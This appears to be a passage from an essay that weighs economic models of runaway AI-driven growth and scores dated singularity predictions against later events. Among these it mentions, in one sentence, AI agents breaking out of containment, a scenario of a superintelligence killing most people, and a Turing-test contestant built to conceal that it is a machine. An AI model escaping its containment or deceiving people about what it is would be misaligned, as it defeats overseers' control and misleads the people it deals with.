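In the last row, computing would account for nearly all spending before the price had fallen that far. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because growth stays at 3% only if the elasticity is very close to 1. He thought it was slightly above 1 in 2005. He suggested it might stay near 1 because, in areas such as weather forecasting, each steady improvement takes several times more computing than the last, so people keep buying more without getting dramatically better forecasts.

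Quiggin reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* and said in the subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. His argument about demand doesn't support that estimate, because it is about what happens when computing gets cheap and would apply equally if superhuman AI arrived tomorrow.

Quiggin applies the argument better in a second repost in November, again called *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He writes that if super-intelligent agents become a reality, they will make AI grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible at present and thinks it would wipe out most of the money invested in data centres, but adds that "no one can tell for sure".

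### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of runaway growth in American economic data. He first ruled out consumer demand as a cause of such growth. Even if people spent almost everything on information, the economy would grow only as fast as the information sector. Since 1929, however, spending across 89 categories of goods and services has tended to shift slightly away from those whose prices fell fastest.

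True runaway growth has to come from production. If firms can easily replace workers with information capital, such as computers and software, they use more of it as it improves. They can also use the extra output to make more of it, so growth speeds up. Nordhaus's simulation assumes a constant number of workers, capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of substitution (a measure of how readily firms replace labour with capital) of 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, the number of workers still limits output, and growth in output per person eventually falls to zero.

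He derived six tests from this model. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab includes three of them in *Tracking the economic singularity*, a tracker it updates monthly.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labour with capital | Ambiguous | Not tracked: hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No | Neutral |
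| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked: could go either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked: no regular data |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year. He extended the two positive trends in a straight line and concluded that it was at least 100 years away. In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson counts four of the six predictions as rejected by the data, although Nordhaus calls one of those four results ambiguous in his revised paper.

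The straight lines are the weak part of his method, because an accelerating process such as the one in his own simulation will reach a given point sooner than a straight line through its early years would.

The Stanford tracker compares each of its 12 indicators with the range expected from its behaviour up to 2019, and counts a result in the top 5% of that range as strong evidence. In July 2026, two gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The neutral ones include growth in output and in productivity, where a transformation would have to show up eventually. Both strong results continue upward trends that began before language models, so they may have little to do with AI. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

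### A normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful AI might take decades to change the economy. They distinguish between inventing methods, turning them into useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Laboratories can speed up the first stage, but the later ones depend on training, regulation and trust. For example, a program that warned hospitals of sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

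"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the whole factory around many small motors. According to AEI, the American transition from steam took about 50 years, from the 1890s to the 1940s.

AI may spread faster than electric motors did because people can use it on computers and phones they already own. A capable agent could also help a company reorganise, which a motor could not. But even an agent that could do a clerk's job well would need access to records, and someone would have to be responsible for its mistakes.

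The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of a paper from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, expects a future somewhere between normal technology and explosive growth. He compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The tasks that people still do are the weak links, and they will delay the effects of AI without preventing them. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly every weak link. (After finishing the paper, he took leave to work for Anthropic.)

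Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the intelligence explosion began long ago, so she denies that a sudden change is coming. Bryson (2026), in *AI will not "launch" again*, writes that superintelligence has been under way for "the 10,000 years we've had writing", and that writing let people pool their knowledge and multiply. The earliest known writing is a little over 5,000 years old, but her argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. She argues that a literate society is already far more intelligent than any individual and that AI is its latest tool.

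A good example of slow work, from Bryson, is caring for one disabled person, which can take all of a carer's time and will never "scale" as a website does. She concludes that the urgent problem is how to share wealth, which is a matter for governments. But an explosion that began with writing could enter a much faster stage. The Industrial Revolution came thousands of years after writing, and it changed most people's lives within a few generations.

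### The figures so far

AI has had little visible effect on productivity. *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* (Quiggin, 2026) says that, four years after the launch of ChatGPT, AI's main economic effects have been a stock market boom and huge investment in data centres. It describes the investment as a bet on demand that has yet to emerge.

Adoption of generative AI is growing, but most use is light. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by Stanford University's Jon Hartley and colleagues that usage rose from about 30% at the end of 2024 to 36% a year later. But only about 13% of working-age adults used generative AI every day, and by mid-2025 it was involved in 5.7% of working hours.

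Some economists see a larger effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that output in information and communications had risen while employment there fell. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics took this as a sign that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth". But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour also rises when firms shed workers they no longer need after a downturn. Across the economy, output has grown at about its earlier pace while labour growth has slowed by 1.3 percentage points a year. Investment in machines has also slowed, which is hard to explain if machines are replacing the workers.

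Quiggin recalls economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity gains arrived in the 1990s but did not last. Early impressions can also be too pessimistic. Noah Smith's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (2026) quotes Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Information technology was already driving a productivity boom when Krugman wrote that.

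The figures so far are evidence against predictions that the economy would be transformed by now. They are much weaker evidence about 2040, because the economy could look ordinary in the early decades of Nordhaus's simulation.

### How fast could growth go?

Forecasts differ enormously. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next few years, according to Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*. At the other extreme, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest asking how much richer we will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate:

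| Growth a year | Where the figure comes from | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | US average per person for 150 years | 1.3 times |
| 4.5% | Middle of Moll and Imas's suggested range | 1.9 times |
| 7% | The investment firm ARK Invest, in Harford | 2.8 times |
| 15% | Top of the range suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | 8 times |
| 30% | The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner | 51 times |
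| 100% | Moll and Imas's reading of Douglas | 32,768 times |

Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because it would require all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People go on spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
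- Customers can afford the output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI speeds up research explosively.

Moll and Imas have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI might affect the economy. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's intellectual work by 2030, nearly one in five people who do such work is unemployed, and economic growth reaches 15% a year. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

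Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, in its model, growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. By the fixed-proportions formula, automating 30% of the work gives a one-time 43% increase in output. If that increase took two years, growth would be nearly 20% a year. Growth can therefore look explosive without lasting, so it matters how quickly the automation happens and whether more follows.

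History doesn't settle the dispute either. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one debater makes Hanson's point about the farming and industrial revolutions, and adds that poor countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with rich ones. But those countries could copy existing machines and methods. Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about how to read the history of technology, and much less about AI itself.

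### Robots and automatic laboratories

The best reply to all these critics is that AI won't remain only software. If robots can do physical work as cheaply as people, the 80 workers in the earlier example stop being a bottleneck. Growth then depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. If robots and the factories and mines that supply them could produce a complete copy of themselves every two years, the economy could grow by 41% a year without any increase in intelligence.

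Output could become infinite in a finite time even if Nordhaus's condition about replacing labour doesn't hold at first. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data makes machines more productive until they can replace people task by task. Combined with investment, this is enough to produce that result, even if each extra piece of data helps much less than the last.

Robots could also speed up the experiments that Kelly had in mind. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 possible drugs to test and can run 100 month-long tests at a time. The job takes ten months. With ten times as many robots it takes one month, and an AI that correctly picked the best 100 drugs would save just as much time. But if researchers need the results of each round to plan the next, ten rounds take ten months however many robots they have. Finding out whether a treatment makes people live longer could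 take decades, unless some early sign reliably predicts the result.

Faster research would matter more in the long run than a single round of automation. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares inventions to the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb stopped raising productivity once everyone had one. The dynamo kept leading to further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive. AI would be like the microscope if it ran laboratories well, but like the light bulb if it only made office work cheaper.

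The Stanford tracker includes a measure of how close machines are to making more machines without people. It estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics ultimately goes to the owners of capital and how much goes to workers, across the whole supply chain. If robots did all the work from the mine to the finished chip, capital's share would be 100%. In July 2026, capital's share was flat or slightly falling.

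## How accurate have the forecasters and their critics been?

Economic data can't yet settle what will happen by 2045, but the dates of many older predictions have already passed. We can score both sides by counting only claims that come with a date and a test that people can apply when the date arrives. "A computer will beat the world chess champion by 1967" counts. "Machines will surpass us one day" doesn't, because it has no date, and neither does "life will be unrecognisable by 2045", because it has no test.

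The rule is harder on critics in one way, because a prediction that something won't happen by a given date can't be confirmed until that date. If human-level AI arrived tomorrow, it would confirm a forecast that it will arrive by 2045 and refute a claim that it won't arrive before 2300. If it never arrives, the forecast fails at the end of 2045, but the claim can't be confirmed until 2300. We should therefore expect critics to have few confirmed predictions so far, even if they are right.

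### Promises that ran out

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, made four predictions in a 1957 lecture. Within ten years, he said, a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), would prove an important new theorem and would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the lecture. The theorem took about as long, if we count a program's 1996 proof of an algebra conjecture from the 1930s. The predictions about music and psychology are hard to score, because the result depends on which critics and theories we count.

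In 1965 Simon went further and predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *Life* later quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Critics like to cite that quotation, but Minsky said he had been misquoted, so it is fairer to judge him by his own writing.

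| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Wrong: 1997 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work | 1985 | Wrong |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI substantially solved "within a generation" | About 1997 | Wrong |
| Good, 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Wrong |
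| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open, with no agreed test |

Every expired forecast in the table was too early. That counts against the claim that human-level AI would come soon, but not against the claim that it is possible. A computer did eventually become chess champion, as Simon had predicted. The list is also unfair to forecasters as a group, because people remember the most embarrassing examples.

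Vinge knew about this record when he made his own prediction. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for 30 years. The deadline in "thirty years from now" moves each time someone repeats the phrase, so Vinge gave a fixed window of 2005 to 2030. He also expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023, but nobody can check whether the means exist until someone creates it, so only the window can be scored.

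Vinge's forecast has four years left to come true. AI can now prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but he predicted a superhuman intellect that would set off runaway progress, and no system has done that yet. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is harder to judge. People will be able to check how much computing $1,000 buys by then, but they could easily disagree about whether human life has been "irreversibly transformed".

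### Kurzweil marks his own work

Kurzweil has made so many predictions for specific years that people can calculate a success rate. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described 2009, 2019 and 2029 in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he judged 147 of his predictions for 2009, rating 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct (off by a year or two), 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, which gives 127 out of 147, or 86%.

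Stuart Armstrong, who also studied predictions of human-level AI with Sotala, organised an independent check in 2013. He divided the material about 2009 into 172 predictions, and nine volunteers from LessWrong made 531 assessments of them on a five-point scale from true to false. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019.

| Volunteers' verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
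|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 14% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 19% | 15% |
| False | 24% | 52% |

The top two rows add up to 42% for 2009, about half of Kurzweil's own figure, and 24% for 2019. The volunteers are unlikely to have been hostile, since many people on the LessWrong forum expect a singularity. Their score differs from Kurzweil's partly because the lists of predictions were different and partly because of how each was marked. Kurzweil gave himself credit for near misses, and he knew what he had meant by each prediction, while the volunteers had only what he had written.

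The two columns show that he did much worse over 20 years than over ten. Neither percentage measures how good a forecaster he is, because an easy prediction counts as much as a bold one. To judge that, we would need to compare him with someone else who had answered the same questions in 1999, and nobody did.

One of his predictions for 2019 is typical of his mistakes. He expected $1,000 (in 1999 dollars) to buy a computer that matched the human brain, which he then put at 20 million billion calculations per second. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2019 performed about 13 trillion per second at ordinary precision, 1,500 times too few. At the lower precision that AI programs can use, it performed about 110 trillion, 180 times too few. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, those gaps equal about 16 and 11 years of progress.

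Some of his other misses also look late rather than simply wrong. He wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to use automated personalities as companions and teachers. That was an exaggeration in 2019, but such use is ordinary in 2026. Such predictions should still be scored as false, because the dates are what Kurzweil adds to Good's argument. If the 2045 forecast is off by as much as the hardware forecast was, the singularity would come in the late 2050s, if at all.

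### The bet with Kapor

A wager that Kurzweil made in 2002 has unusually clear terms. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first bet on Long Bets, a website for long-range public predictions, and the $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The two men wrote the rules in advance:

- Three judges hold text conversations with four candidates, one of them a computer and the other three people.
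- Each judge talks to each candidate for two hours, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all.
- The judges then say whether they think each candidate is human, and rank the four from least to most human.
- The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Its median rank must also be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The ranking makes the test harder. A computer could persuade two judges that it is probably a person and still fail if they found most of the real people more convincing.

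Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning *Jeopardy!*, because both reward recalling facts. (IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* nine years later.) He thought that conversation draws on having a body, feelings and a life among other people, and that if a machine lacked these, people would eventually be able to tell it was a machine.

Nobody has yet won the bet, but recent experiments have made Kapor's side look much weaker. In AI21 Labs's 2023 game *Human or Not?*, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a program, then guessed which it was. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when their partner was a program. In a 2024 experiment by Jones and Bergen, people who talked to GPT-4 for five minutes took it for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people. A year later, their judges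 picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person 73% of the time.

That last figure depended on the instructions to play a character. Without them, judges chose the model only 36% of the time. The test was also much easier than the one in the bet, where each interview is 24 times as long and a judge has time to return to an earlier answer or ask about a childhood memory.

A computer that enters will also have to hide some of its abilities, since no human candidate can translate a poem into 20 languages in a few seconds. AI companies generally train their assistants to admit they are machines, so somebody will have to prepare a contestant specially for the test. That looks feasible by 2029. If it happens, Kurzweil will have won his bet, but the bet is about conversation, and finding out whether machines can do people's work will still require a different test.

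### Two critics who changed their minds

Few critics have agreed to a specific date and test for their predictions, as Kapor did. Most have said that human-level AI is a very long way off, and some of the best known have since retracted that claim.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on the limits of computation, reviewed Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He liked Kurzweil and shared his wish to abolish death, but he was not convinced that the singularity would come before 2045, "or even 2300". If forced to guess "at gunpoint", he wrote, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia" of hard work, with some chance of a surprise.

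He avoided worrying about the singularity mainly because researchers couldn't yet answer much easier questions. For the same reason, he avoided working on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He had also tried, at age 12, to write a program that would pass the Turing test. He finished the user interface and the part that splits a sentence into words, but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question.

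Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a century away, and still looked that way when they were five years away. This is a good objection to an estimate of "millennia", but it counts equally against anyone who feels sure that AI is near. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that Moore's law was no use for predicting when AI would arrive.

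By September 2026 Aaronson had reversed his position. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he writes that the singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed. He still unloads his own dishwasher, for example, but doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. He recalls that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists said they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened. He grants that the people who warned of this can sound like followers of an apocalyptic religion, but says that believing them now is like accepting Jesus after he has returned.

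Aaronson asks whether he would have agreed, if someone had sent the news of those weeks back 20 years, that it looked like the beginning of a singularity. He answers yes, and thinks it would be dishonest to change the standard now. In November, after AI had settled several more famous problems in his field, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the past week was very much how he had always imagined the start of a singularity. He hoped that it would be one only for people who work on hard mathematics. He also felt for the first time that a proof about P versus NP was "not far", but he gave no date, and most of the forecasts he used to doubt also lacked one.

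His test is useful against sceptics who forget what they once said, but it has a weakness. In 2006 most people would have assumed that a machine able to solve a Millennium problem could do nearly any other intellectual job. They would have taken the news as proof of human-level AI. That would have been a mistake, because today's systems are much better at some kinds of work than at others. Strictly, Aaronson's estimate of "centuries" will be proved wrong only when human-level AI arrives, but he no longer defends it.

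The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind in a similar way and was much more distressed by it. In 2008 he told IEEE Spectrum that the singularity might happen some day, but he doubted it would come in the next couple of centuries. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) links to an interview from the same month. In it, he said he preferred a world where computers were "still very very stupid", and he thought Kurzweil's ideas would "spell the end of human life" if they came to pass.

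Douglas Hofstadter kept looking for signs that computers were still stupid. In 2022 he published a set of absurd questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they were sensible. For example, it gave a world record for walking across the English Channel. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes his conclusion that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes".

A year later, Hofstadter said in a podcast interview that he had expected AI to take hundreds of years, a remark listed among the chapter titles in Lifeboat Foundation's *Gödel, Escher, Bach author Doug Hofstadter on why today’s AI terrifies him*. He had thought that a network in which signals travel only forwards could not think deeply, but now called that view naive, according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth*. He feared that AI would become as incomprehensible to people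 as people are to cockroaches, and said he found the thought terrifying and hated it.

The change was less sudden than it looked. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. His view of what a singularity would mean for people also stayed much the same from 2008 to 2023. He had always expected it to be dreadful, and had taken comfort in believing it was centuries away.

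Aaronson and Hofstadter are not a random sample of sceptics, because famous sceptics who recant get far more attention than those who don't. But both had attached rough timescales to their doubts, so anyone can tell that they changed their minds.

### A test without a date

In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report on the singularity, neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed a Turing test for consciousness but gave no date by which a machine would pass it. The test is to show a machine a picture and ask for a concise description of what is going on in it, including how the objects relate to one another. They wrote that no machine came close to passing.

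AI assistants now describe photographs well enough to help blind people get around, but few people conclude that the assistants are conscious. Tononi's own theory ties consciousness to the way the parts of a system physically affect one another, and on that basis he and Koch later argued that an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, whatever it could do. The machines passed the test, but it turned out to measure something other than consciousness. Aaronson complains that sceptics demand a new feat after each success. Sometimes they are evading the evidence, but sometimes a success does show that the feat was easier than everyone supposed, as it did with chess.

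A hardware forecast in the same report proved accurate. John Horgan, who dismissed the singularity, accepted that supercomputers would pass ten quadrillion operations per second within a decade if trends continued. Japan's K computer did so in 2011. Sceptics often shared believers' expectations about hardware but disagreed with them about what it would make possible.

### Ten years away, and always will be

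Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, ended *In the Year 9595* (2012) with a joking prediction about the singularity: "we are 10 years away … and always will be." He was reporting from a Singularity Summit in New York, where he had to give his talk early because a computer scientist's swarm of small robots wouldn't work. Either a wireless microphone or the room's network was interfering with the robots, and nobody could work out how to fix the problem.

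Only the arrival of a singularity could settle Shermer's prediction, by proving it wrong. Each year without one is consistent with his prediction but doesn't confirm it, because a singularity could still come the following year.

The joke can be checked as a claim about forecasters, and it doesn't fit Kurzweil or Vinge, the two he would most want it to fit. Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, which was 30 years away then and is three years away now. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Kurzweil was still giving 2029 as the date for machines to surpass human intelligence, as Forbes (2009) reported. Vinge's forecast window hasn't moved either.

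Shermer also distrusts any prophet who expects the biggest event in history within his own lifetime, and asks for a prediction about the year 2525 or 7510 for once. A reader found him an example in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a writer who fears that machines will take over asks people to imagine a hundred thousand years of mechanical progress.

The column also makes a more ordinary prediction, that we are "centuries away" from AI that matches human intelligence. Shermer reasoned that scientists couldn't explain how a roundworm thinks, so they were in no position to program a human mind. Developers have since made a lot of progress without such an explanation, so his reason no longer holds, but that doesn't by itself prove him wrong. He remains interested in the sceptical case, and hosted Steven Pinker on his podcast in Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

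Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has changed his views less than Aaronson or Hofstadter. In 2008 he told IEEE Spectrum that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". People can picture all sorts of futures, he said, citing the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars that he had heard about as a child and that never came. He added that processing power alone doesn't magically solve problems.

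His target in 2026 is narrower. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most stories in which AI exterminates humanity "preposterous", beginning with the one in which a machine makes paperclips out of our bodies. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined because he thinks debates reward clever put-downs, and said that bets should be about "verifiable predictions". In November he set out his case at length. Robbins (2026) describes it in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice. According to Robbins, Pinker calls intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, which is close to what he said about processing power 18 years earlier. Robbins also finds that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

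Pinker's 2008 statement gave no date or test, so events can't have proved it right or wrong. His opponents have taken more of a risk by giving dates. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Pinker points out that Alexander and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year, which was about six weeks away when he wrote. They also said that their median dates were somewhat later, so if the events predicted for 2027 don't happen, that would count against their forecast but not disprove it.

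### "Moods with decimal points"

Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five to one in three. Pinker, quoted by Robbins, calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

The standard way to score a probability forecast is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.06 if the event doesn't happen and 0.56 if it does. A single result can't show whether 25% was a sensible estimate, but an average over hundreds of forecasts is good evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Extinction can happen only once, so Pinker is right that nobody has a track record of predicting it. But the people who estimate its probability also forecast other things, and those forecasts can be scored.

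In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large group to estimate the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, put it at 2.3%, and specialists put it at 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. On the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the specialists 0.84. A guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

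AI researchers have made the same kind of mistake. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median researcher expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022. Simon and Minsky overestimated how quickly AI would progress, but careful forecasters in the past decade have more often underestimated it, at least for work done in words and symbols. Their forecasts for physical work, such as the survey's median forecast of 2027 for driving a truck, may yet turn out differently.

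### How far apart are the experts?

The dates in expert surveys also depend heavily on how a question is worded, so they are better evidence of how researchers feel about the question than of when something will happen. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. They asked other researchers when machines could take over every occupation, and that forecast gave even odds by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, yet the two dates are 69 years apart.

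A later survey in the series had 1,580 respondents. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He stresses that most of them were academics with no tie to an AI company. That is a fair reply to people who say the companies invented the danger to sell their products, but it doesn't show that the researchers' estimates are accurate.

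In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked an outside panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both answers assume that the milestone comes this century, and the medians would be later if they included the chance each person gave to its coming later or never.

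These dates are close to earlier predictions. In 2009, according to Forbes, those who doubted Kurzweil thought machines would need another 40 to 100 years to surpass human intelligence, or until between 2049 and 2109. The panel's medians fall at the early end of that range, despite the progress in AI in the meantime.

People who work at AI companies expect much faster progress than the public does. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff see new models before anyone else, but many own shares in the company, and people who doubt that AI will achieve much are unlikely to apply for jobs there.

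The two surveys don't directly contradict each other. A machine could make one great discovery in chemistry and still be a poor lawyer, so someone could consistently expect the discovery by 2030 and the broad milestone in 2050. Both groups gave their answers before the most famous mathematical results of the autumn. Even the Riemann proof wouldn't settle Anthropic's question, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and someone would have to decide whether the proof is on the level of Nobel-winning work.

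### Could AI do the job?

Epoch AI tried a more direct test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work, mostly AI research, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

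The two models are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so a 17-point gap on real work is a reason to be cautious about the index. Benchmark questions tend to have definite answers. Epoch AI's research tasks also required the models to decide what was worth finding out. On those tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They did best on a more clearly defined job, analysing a data centre, where two Claude models worked about as well as a contractor.

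The scores reflect one small organisation's standards, and its staff graded the models by comparison with themselves. A model that scores 82% might be very useful to an employer with lower standards. But on this evidence, human-level AI had not arrived by November 2026. The mathematics alone does not fulfil Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts, which run until the end of the decade.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters for the forecast of runaway improvement as well as for the dates, because a machine that can't identify the better of two pieces of research will have trouble choosing which of its own ideas to build on.
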